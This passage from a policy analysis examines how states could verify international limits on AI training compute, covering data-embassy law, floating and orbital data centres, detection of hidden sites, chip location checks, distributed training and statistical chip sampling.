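Saudi Arabia has proposed similar protection on a much larger scale. Its draft Global AI Hub Law would create three kinds of "hub". Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) defines a hub as a data centre in the kingdom, or a physically isolated and clearly marked part of one.

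The law still appears to be a draft. The Saudi communications regulator, CST, took comments on it from 14 April to 14 May 2025 (CST, 2025). The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026, and there seem to be no reports of its adoption since. According to Reed Smith, a law firm, it would take effect 60 days after official publication. The earliest it could take effect is therefore February 2027.

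The draft is mainly about hosting data rather than auditing training runs, so the last two columns of this table are inferred from how lawyers describe the draft's terms.

| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | Could Saudi officials count the chips? | Could they read the training logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government (the "guest country") | The guest country's | Only with its consent, except in emergencies | Only with its consent |
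| Extended | An approved operator, under a treaty with the guest country | The guest country's | Depends on the treaty | Probably only with the guest country's consent |
| Virtual | A provider based in Saudi Arabia | For customers' content, that of the customer's home state | Probably yes | Normally through the customer's home state |

The private hub most resembles a ship under a foreign flag. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, gives fire and national emergencies as examples of the critical threats that would let Saudi authorities enter. A Saudi minister could argue that a dangerous training run is a national emergency, but the guest country would disagree, and only it would know what was on the chips.

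An extended hub is operated by an intermediary company, which gives Saudi officials another place to seek information. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* notes that operators remain subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless specifically exempted. Even if officials couldn't enter the data hall, they could perhaps demand its electricity bills from the operator's office in Riyadh.

In a virtual hub, the foreign state's protection covers the customer's content but apparently not the building. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, this content includes the software and data that a customer stores or processes, so the protection would probably cover training code and finished weights. The foreign state's courts and authorities have exclusive jurisdiction over the content, and Al Tamimi & Company (2025) add that those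 authorities are to exercise oversight, investigation and enforcement powers. So an inspector from the customer's home state would have a better claim to the logs than one from the host state, which reverses the usual position under the *Lotus* rule.

Saudi Arabia would keep the power to act in virtual hubs if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content might be a harmful act against the kingdom "or any other state". A third country with evidence of a forbidden run could ask it to use this power. Saudi Arabia would then have to weigh stopping the run against upsetting a customer.

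It could also end any hub arrangement to protect its national security, but the hub's protections wouldn't end immediately. Al Tamimi & Company gives 120 days as an example for virtual hubs, and says private and extended hubs would keep their privileges for whatever period the treaty sets. In 120 days, 10,000 H100s could perform 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The virtual hub also makes flags of convenience possible. The content must be governed by the law of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, and incorporating a subsidiary is cheap. A developer who disliked its own country's AI rules could rent through a subsidiary in a more lenient one. Saudi Arabia would have to approve each foreign state first, so it could exclude the worst ones. But it would have the same conflict of interest as a ship registry, because it would be vetting applicants whose business it wanted.

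Other hosts want that business too. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* lists investment and stronger demand for computing among a host's gains. Since 2018, Bahrain has had a law that allows foreign law to apply in approved data centres, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper*. India and the Emirates are considering digital embassies on each other's soil. EnterpriseAM's *How it works* describes this plan as part of a partnership that includes 8 exaflops of computing (8×10¹⁸ operations per second). At 40% efficiency, a system of that speed would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 36 days.

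Hosts that compete for foreign governments' computing will be tempted to offer stronger immunity, much as ship registries compete on fees. This is easiest to prevent before anyone signs an agreement. The World Economic Forum's model framework already recommends independent audits, AI safety evaluations suited to the workload, and a joint commission to review records. A host could add a clause that gives advance consent to inspections of any hub with more than a set number of chips. Such a clause would allow inspections of a hall with 10,000 H100s while keeping Estonia's ten datasets private.

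In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest making inspection easier by putting chips in a "neutral data centre" in a third country. The inspecting and inspected states would share physical control of the site, and normally nothing could go in or out unless both consented. A state that moved some of its chips there would risk losing them if it broke the agreement. It would also be keeping its secrets in a building that its rival helps to guard. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

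### Reaching the operator through its nationality

A state that can't enter a foreign data centre may still be able to give orders to the company that runs it. This is closer to dealing with a shipowner than with a flag state. In the BBC China case, the German owner directed its ship to Italy.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often this might work. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, up to the third quarter of 2024. They recorded where each project's operator was headquartered and weighted the projects by investment, as a rough stand-in for computing power.

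| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country, if not China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | Close to 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The row of unidentified operators makes the result much less precise than it looks. The American share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if American companies ran none of those projects, to 84%, if they ran all of them. The Chinese share could be anywhere from 5% to 41%, and Richardson and colleagues think their figures for China are probably too low because its projects are poorly documented. The data also end before the large Gulf deals of 2025. But even the lowest American figure is several times the share that host countries' own companies are known to run.

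Both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. A government could also order an operator to cut off a customer, which would stop a training run faster than most inspections could. A data centre that a host state built for digital sovereignty may therefore be subject to US authority as well if it is run by an American company. This gives the United States a way to exert control over chips it has already exported.

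But as at Sines, an order to an operator doesn't let foreign officials into the building and may not reach the tenant's code. The host state can also forbid the company to comply. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states with data centres on their own territory are better placed to enforce rules, because other states often contest enforcement from abroad. Data embassies would make such conflicts worse. An American company running an extended hub in Saudi Arabia for a third country could receive an order from the US government to produce records that the third country regards as its own.

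### Containers, and jobs that move without them

Some operators may soon have a military reason to want computing that can move. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) recounts that drone strikes hit Amazon's data centres in West Asia in March 2026, and that airports and a stock market shut down. Legal inviolability keeps the host's police out of a data centre but does not protect it from such strikes.

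The simplest mobile data centre is a shipping container with servers in it. A 40-foot container could hold about eight of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, or 576 chips. If each chip did twice the useful work of an H100, the container would match about 1,150 H100s and could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over eight months. That is just within the roughly nine months that a training run can sensibly last.

Such a container is harder to hide than its size suggests because it would draw more than a megawatt, which requires a large grid connection or more than five tonnes of diesel a day. It also could not easily train a model while travelling. The operator would have to save the model's state, disconnect everything, drive to the next site and resume training there.

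A container on land is always in some state's territory, so the *Lotus* rule always applies. Moving it across a border only changes which state hosts it. But an inspection agreement may name addresses, as New START did with its lists of sites, and a container can leave its address overnight. An agreement that covered containers would need to list the chips themselves and require notice before they moved.

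A developer can change host states more easily by moving the job and leaving the chips behind. To continue a run elsewhere, it needs the weights and some additional numbers used to update them, which together take up to about 16 bytes per weight. For a trillion weights, that comes to 16 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in just over 20 minutes. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP did half its work in each of two countries, each host would see only 5×10²⁴ FLOP.

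Some companies advertise this kind of movement. G42, an Emirati company, offers "digital embassies" in which a customer's national law is meant to keep applying as its work moves between data centres. The Technology Express compares this to a flag that travels with the workload. A navy can find a ship, but to inspect a workload of this kind, a government would have to know where it was running that day and ask both the host and the state whose law travelled with it.

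Harack and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, because nine containers in nine countries would matter as much as one hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### Floating data centres

Floating data centres have mostly been small or experimental. In March 2025 the shipping company NYK, the city of Yokohama and three partners agreed to test a containerised, solar-powered data centre on a floating platform about 80 metres long. The platform is moored in Yokohama, so Japan is the host state and flag-state jurisdiction is hardly an issue.

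In July 2025, Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, another Japanese shipping company, agreed on a more ambitious plan with Kinetics, a sister company of the Turkish power-ship operator Karpowership. They plan to convert a 120-metre ship into a data centre of 20 to 73 megawatts and start operating it in 2027. They don't appear to have announced which country's flag it will fly.

At about 758 H100s per megawatt, the rate for a land site with its cooling, the ship could carry between 15,000 and 55,000 of them:

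| Power | H100s | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | 15,000 | 19 days | 2.6 years |
| 73 megawatts | 55,000 | 5 days | 9 months |

The largest version could therefore just about match the biggest known training run, even with older chips.

The legal position of a floating data centre would depend on where it was. In port, local officials could inspect it much like a building on land. Farther out but within 200 nautical miles of the coast, the Law of the Sea convention gives the coastal state exclusive jurisdiction over structures used for economic purposes. A barge fixed to the seabed would probably count as a structure. The owner of a vessel with its own engines would argue that it is a ship exercising freedom of navigation, and the flag state would have good reason to agree. On the high seas, only the flag state could authorise an inspection.

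If computing moved to ships on the high seas, the rules for inspecting ships would apply to it almost unchanged, including those that don't work on land. A navy would first need a new agreement with the flag state, because the existing ones cover weapons. It could then wait alongside for four hours, board on the flag state's deemed consent and find the chips still running. The crew could delete the logs while the navy was boarding, but they couldn't hide 55,000 chips.

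A ship would have to refuel repeatedly during a long training run. If it generated 73 megawatts from oil, it would burn about 350 tonnes a day, so 10,000 tonnes would last four weeks. A nine-month run would require refuelling about nine times, in port or from another ship. Governments could use this need for fuel to press for access, as the Security Council did with North Korean ships. That wouldn't work against a smaller run, because 10²⁵ FLOP would take the ship only about five days and less than 2,000 tonnes of fuel. It could leave port with the training data on board and return with a finished model. Any inspection on its return would come after the run, and the crew might already have sent the weights ashore by satellite.

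Ordinary business doesn't require putting a data centre in the open ocean. Floating data centres are attractive mainly where land is scarce or the grid is full, and both are good reasons to moor them in a harbour, close to customers. A developer who took one into the open ocean to avoid attention would spend much more on fuel, have poor network connections, and attract that attention anyway.

### Computing in orbit

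Satellites already have something like a flag state. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, whichever countries it passes over. No state owns orbit, so a satellite is in the position of a ship on the high seas throughout its working life.

Joseph Yaffe wants to extend this rule to data. He is chief legal officer of Aetherflux, a company developing computing in space. In *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), he proposes treating an American-licensed satellite as American soil for data privacy and export control. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations, where data go up or come down. To qualify, operators would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

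Yaffe's company would benefit from the rule, but the rule is a sensible answer to the question he asks, since a bank can't follow a new data law every few minutes. It would work less well for inspections. Only the state of registry would be entitled to examine an orbiting training run, and that state would often be the developer's own. Other governments could only watch the ground stations, which a developer can choose.

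Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets parties inspect each other's stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a basis of reciprocity and with advance notice. Space law gives no such right for satellites in orbit. Even with permission, visiting a satellite would cost far more than visiting a data centre, and the satellite would have no room for inspectors.

The practical time to inspect a satellite's chips is before launch, while they are still in some state's territory. A launch site resembles a port that every satellite has to pass through once. An agreement among the few countries with large launch industries could require a count of the chips on board. Satellites also have less scope for flags of convenience than ships do, because the 1975 Registration Convention allows only a launching state to register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the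 satellite, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it.

For now, power and size limit orbital computing far more than law does. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. That chip would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

To do it in 29 days, the satellites would need 10,000 H100s and, at the same power per chip as on land, about 13 megawatts. The International Space Station's solar arrays supply around 100 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of that. Solar panels that convert 30% of sunlight produce about 400 watts per square metre in orbit, so the panels would cover roughly 33,000 square metres, or between four and five football pitches. Because there is no air or water to carry the heat away, the satellites would also need about 16,000 square metres of radiators,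 assuming they run at room temperature and shed heat from both sides.

Newer chips need less power for the same work, and companies can divide the load among many satellites. In November 2025 Google described a design with 81 satellites flying close together and exchanging data by laser. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites for orbital data centres. If each had 100 kilowatts, about 130 of them, a small fraction of SpaceX's plan, could run the 10,000 H100s. The present limits on orbital computing may therefore not last, and governments would be wise to agree on pre-launch checks while there are few satellites to check.

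### AI in vehicles and weapons

Drones, vehicles and robots can also carry AI, but their onboard computers are much too small for a large training run. Another state would instead want to check which model a device contains and what the device may do with it.

Harack and colleagues consider AI-enabled weapons much harder to check than data centres. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate verification for AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still only limited after the same five years. The main obstacle is political, because almost any detail of a weapon's design might help an enemy defeat it. A state therefore has good reason to refuse an inspection even when it is obeying the rules.

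The owner could show inspectors that the AI has no physical connection to the trigger, but the inspectors would have to look inside the weapon, and the owner could get around the rule by having an AI system elsewhere send the order to fire. The owner could also prove that the device contains an approved model, but could install a different one as soon as the inspectors leave. Preventing this would take special hardware that might be several years away, and a strict version of this safeguard would also block the routine updates that armed forces rely on.

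The owner could instead keep a log of what the weapon did and release it later. To make the log hard to rewrite, the device would regularly send out a short code calculated from each batch of records. The code wouldn't reveal the records, but it would no longer match them if anyone changed them. After a war, inspectors could then check what the weapon had done, without having learned its position during the fighting. Harack and colleagues think states might not accept even this delayed disclosure.

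These objections are strongest for weapons, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that civilian devices may be easier to inspect. For weapons, inspectors could learn more by starting with the model's training. A drone's owner can keep it in a military hangar or send it across a border, but if its model needed a large training run, that run used thousands of chips that somebody had to house, power and cool.

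## Finding computing that nobody has declared

Inspectors need to know where to look. In the 1980s the IAEA checked the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared but missed a secret weapons programme, part of which Iraq ran in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors visited regularly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) attributes this failure partly to the agency's reliance on routine checks of known facilities. A right to request challenge inspections doesn't solve this problem, because the requesting government has to say where the inspectors should go.

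A state that wanted to break an AI agreement could declare most of its data centres honestly, leave one off the list and train the forbidden model there. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well governments could find such a site. They divide enforcement into watching declared chips, tracking newly made ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as the computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first of the three to become impossible. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings of that size to check.

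### Cooling equipment and electricity

A government can search satellite images for data centres without anyone's cooperation. The most useful thing to look for is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, with cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside it. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so towers beside such a small building are suspicious. With fewer chips, the equipment becomes ordinary:

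| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | If nobody tries to hide the site | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | Detectable | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a chiller plant, unusual for the building's size | Mostly detectable | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | Hard to distinguish | 29 days |
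| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Not distinguishable from outside | 290 days |

The last column uses the rate of useful work per H100 given earlier. A site with 1,000 H100s could look like a supermarket from above and still pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft within a month.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many ordinary buildings the program misidentified as data centres, which would matter to an agency that can make 20 inspections a year.

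The 10-megawatt point is a measure of power, and chips keep doing more computing per watt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a hall just under 10 megawatts would hold about four times as much computing after three years and be no easier to see.

Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph buildings from the side, but they need access to the host country's airspace, and their pictures still show only the outside of a building.

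Electricity records can reveal a data centre inside an ordinary-looking building. A data centre's load is high and nearly flat, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. A hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts would be harder to pick out, because millions of American businesses have a similar load.

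Utilities hold electricity records, so a foreign government usually needs the host state's help to get them. Scher and colleagues expect states to share this data more readily than other intelligence. They also note that power lines show up in satellite images, and they doubt that any large data centre now runs on buried ones. Because an aluminium smelter's power lines could disguise a data centre, they suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to check that nobody has converted it into one.

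A state can avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could secretly supply a few hundred megawatts to a forbidden training run, though not easily.

### Chips without a known owner

Investigators can use sales records and company documents to find people to question about undeclared computing. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

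It is much easier to find out who owns the chips than where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres accounted for 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, but it covered only large sites that analysts could confirm from public sources. A government that also used customs data and spies would presumably find more.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could be larger, though, because known owners can hide chips too. A government planning a violation could take chips from one of its own companies, whose purchases are already in the records.

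They conclude that most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more can be detected if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that the effects of deliberate concealment are very uncertain. They do not cover consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, commercial obstacles, how rivals would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after somebody finds a site.

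Governments could avoid much of the searching by tracking each chip from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to looking for data centres because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. There are tens of thousands of data centres, probably most of them have no AI chips, and some run classified government networks that a state would be very reluctant to open. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors check the location and owner of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. This needs cooperation from the chip makers and every later owner. Chips sold before the system starts would be the hardest to track, and a hidden site would probably use those first.

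Sales paperwork is a poor substitute for such a system. Avellar and Grunewald say Nvidia's chips pass through server builders and a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. They rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, partly because people can forge the documents. A matching serial number is weak evidence too. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors.

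Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a way to check chips without sending inspectors to data centres. Officials would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If 5% of the chips had gone to a hidden site too far away to return them in time, 60 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The owners would have to cooperate, but a refusal would give officials a lead. The burden would be small, since data centres already remove faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators had to replace about 0.45% a year.

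### Measuring how far away a chip is

Some AI chips contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity over a network, and this makes it possible to check their location remotely. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message that only the right key can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, according to a draft standard from IETF (2026), the body that sets internet standards. The message has to go there and back, so:

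greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond its reply takes. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

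A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a paper on locating computers by internet delay, explains that data often take indirect routes for commercial or political reasons. If a detour increased the Johor chip's reply time to 25 milliseconds, inspectors could conclude only that the chip was within 2,500 kilometres, which would not rule out Hainan.

To narrow down a chip's location, the verifier can first measure how long replies normally take over known distances. It can then combine estimates from several landmarks, a method described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank study, puts the precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the method would probably identify little more than the country,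 unless the landmark is very close to the chip.

A cheat can exploit distance estimates that rely on normal network delays. If ordinary traffic covers 50 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time, a reply in 10 milliseconds suggests that the chip is 500 kilometres away. With a direct private fibre line, it could be 1,000 kilometres away. IAPS warns about cheats using "dark fibre", meaning spare cable without the usual congestion and detours. The strict limit of 100 kilometres per millisecond still holds on such a line, but using it rules out fewer places.

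Someone who extracts a chip's key can have another computer answer location checks in its place. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a specialist says that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and very difficult to remove. Scher and Thiergart still suspect that existing chips wouldn't withstand attacks by the most capable states. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a key. The method recognised up to 100% of chips in tests, which is promising, but the tests were small and real use could involve millions of chips.

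Delay checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version, and the proposed Chip Security Act could make some form of location check compulsory.

Delay checks work only if the chip maker supplies the software and the owner keeps the chips connected. Anyone running a hidden site would disconnect them, and chips in storage can't reply either. The checks are therefore best for confirming that declared chips are where they should be. If 10,000 registered chips stop replying, investigators know which owner to question but not where the chips are.

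### Suppliers and staff

Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' documents and public statements to trace the specialised equipment, other than chips, that a hidden data centre needs. A government can order suppliers in its own territory to hand over their records, but it needs cooperation to get records from companies elsewhere.

Supplier records are most useful when the site is unusual. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that putting 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed would take 75 to 100 steel pods and 150 to 200 megawatts of power.

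An underwater data centre would be hard to detect once it was running. At the depth of today's commercial pods, about 35 metres, a current of 0.17 metres per second would keep surface warming within natural variation. Sensors could pick up the hum of the transformers from about 5 to 20 kilometres away, but they would usually have to be inside the host country's territorial sea. Ships and wind farms also make similar sounds.

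Building the site would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables for a site this large. Analysts could track those ships and watch the few shipyards able to make the pods. Repairs would also attract attention. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and technicians have to fix many network faults by hand.

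Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could hide computing more easily underground or in a building disguised as ordinary industry. Deliveries and staff would look normal at such a building, so inspectors would get fewer leads from suppliers. Seismic sensors might detect vibrations from an underground site, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useful only for confirming a suspicion, because somebody has to place them near the site.

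A worker can provide the address of an undeclared site, which most of these methods can't. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. Those totals generally exclude the people who built and maintained the data centres. A state can try to keep the workforce small, vet its members and watch them closely. It may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

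A whistleblower can contact a foreign government without the host's permission, at great personal risk, but a formal whistleblowing programme works better with the host's cooperation. Baker and colleagues propose regular meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. These methods are ready to use now, unlike most technical ones, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government willing to punish informants' families.

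### Checking new buildings and searching suspicious ones

Undeclared chips could also be hidden inside a declared data centre, much as Iraq hid part of its programme at Tuwaitha. Baker and colleagues propose borrowing the IAEA's practice of design information verification. The operator submits its plans, and inspectors visit during construction to compare them with the building and check for hidden rooms. The host and operator must consent before the building is finished. The method is less useful for existing data centres, where the walls are already closed.

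Scher and colleagues propose inspections to find undeclared clusters. Analysts would first identify suspicious sites from satellite images, public information and other leads, and inspectors would then visit them. The host would have to let the inspectors in, but the visit could be simple. Scher and colleagues point out that a large data centre is obvious from the inside because of its racks and cooling equipment, so inspectors could confirm that a building is really a warehouse without reading anyone's files.

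Baker and colleagues consider both practices supplements to stronger methods because a determined state could evade either practice. They expect well-hidden sites, and training split among many small sites, to be hard to find through searches.

### Many small sites instead of one large one

In ordinary training, chips exchange updates constantly, so developers keep them close together. Newer methods need far less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites exchange compressed updates and average them.

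Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, which is below the level at which Clymer's program was reliable. They think a state determined to cheat could easily afford this arrangement even if it cost 30% more than a single site.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled much smaller sites. Each had no more than 16 H100-equivalents, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, and an internet connection of household speed. With up to two years for training, the cheapest arrangements were:

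| Equivalent training in one place | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The FLOP totals overstate what the larger runs achieve. With 34 sites, 63% of the computing is wasted because the copies of the model drift apart and the updates lose detail. Small sites also lack the memory for a large model, so the developer must train a small one for too long. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model no better than a well-planned run of 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP at one site. These figures are extrapolated from smaller experiments, and better methods could improve them. For now, tiny sites seriously threaten a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but using them to compete at the frontier would be very expensive.

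Dividing a run affects each source of leads differently:

| Source | 1 site of 100,000 H100s | 20 sites of 5,000 | 34 sites of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Visible unless well hidden | Each below 10 megawatts | Nothing distinctive |
| Electricity records | A very large, flat load | About 6 megawatts each | About 20 kilowatts each |
| Chip custody and location checks | 100,000 chips missing | 100,000 chips missing | 544 chips missing |
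| Suppliers | Large, specialised orders | Smaller orders for 20 sites | Little beyond ordinary equipment |
| Whistleblowers | Many staff in one place | Staff in 20 places | Possibly a very small team |

Chip custody works best against the 20-site version, because dividing the chips among sites doesn't reduce the number missing. It works much less well against the 34 tiny sites, because their 544 chips are only about 0.003% of the world's 20.2 million. Officials would need to make roughly 110,000 random return requests for a 95% chance of asking for at least one of them.

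A developer may not need its own sites, because it could rent from several cloud providers and keep each part of a training run below the reporting threshold. The providers would have trouble noticing this unless they shared information about their customers, as Ansari notes, and competitors seldom want to do that.

Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as only about 16 H100-equivalents by speed but have three times the memory of 16 H100s, so they can hold a larger model. A memory limit would close this gap at sites that inspectors know about.

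Dividing a training run among several sites also creates network traffic between them. An intelligence agency might notice sites that exchange data at regular intervals for months. However, a connection of 100 megabits per second is ordinary, and the developer can encrypt and disguise the traffic. Rahman warns that even inspectors who find one of the sites might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run.

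## Counting chips and re-running declared training on site

At a declared data centre, inspectors start with a list of the chips and, if the agreement requires it, a declaration of what those chips have been running. They can check the list with a torch and a barcode reader. To check what the chips ran, they depend on records that the site began to keep before they arrived, because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, computing leaves no physical traces that separate permitted from prohibited work.

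### Inside the hall

Suppose the declaration lists 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers of eight chips each. The inspectors first have the operator sign the list, so that nobody can correct it later. They seal the server cases and the loading doors and put cameras on the exits. Once the seals and cameras are in place, they draw serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out three checks for each chip. The inspector confirms the serial number, reads any activity log on the chip, and looks for signs of tampering. Chipmakers often burn the serial number into the chip itself, and a match suggests that the operator hasn't secretly sold the chip. But a smuggler can copy a sticker showing the number, so the inspector should also read the number electronically and make the chip do a short calculation.

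The operator can allow these checks in the hall or send the servers to a neutral site after removing their storage drives. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, ten inspectors would need a year for the whole hall but about a week and a half for a sample of 300.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could start visiting sites, counting chips and using security cameras immediately if they had physical access. A count can be out of date soon after the inspectors leave, so they have to rely on seals and cameras between visits.

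None of this reveals what the chips compute, but Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical way to limit it. The operator would wire the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A slow link can carry a chatbot's replies but not the updates that chips normally exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. On its own, a group of 128 H100s would take more than six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴. The wiring would also stop the hall from training large models that the agreement allows, and training methods that need little communication would weaken the limit.

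### How many chips to draw

Suppose the operator has misused a share f of its chips and the inspectors draw n chips at random. Each draw misses the misused chips with probability 1 − f, and all n draws miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so:

chance of catching at least one misused chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, which gives the inspectors a 95% chance.

| Share misused | Draws for a 95% chance | Misused chips in a hall of 10,000 | Misused chips in a country with 1 million |
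|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 | 1,000 |

The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, which works well as long as the total is much larger than the sample. In a single hall, 1% is only 100 chips, too few for a large training run, but in a country with a million declared chips it is 10,000, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. With 300 draws, inspectors would still have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 10,000. They therefore get the most from each draw if they treat all of a country's chips as one pool. Pooling also helps them detect a shared run to which several companies each lend a few chips.

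An operator can lower the odds of detection by moving chips before the draw. If it hears about the visit before it signs the list, it can replace 80 of its 100 misused chips with clean ones. That cuts f to 0.2% and the inspectors' chance of finding a misused chip to 45%. After the draw, the operator can claim that a misused chip in the sample has just failed and been sent for scrap, so inspectors should insist on seeing broken chips too.

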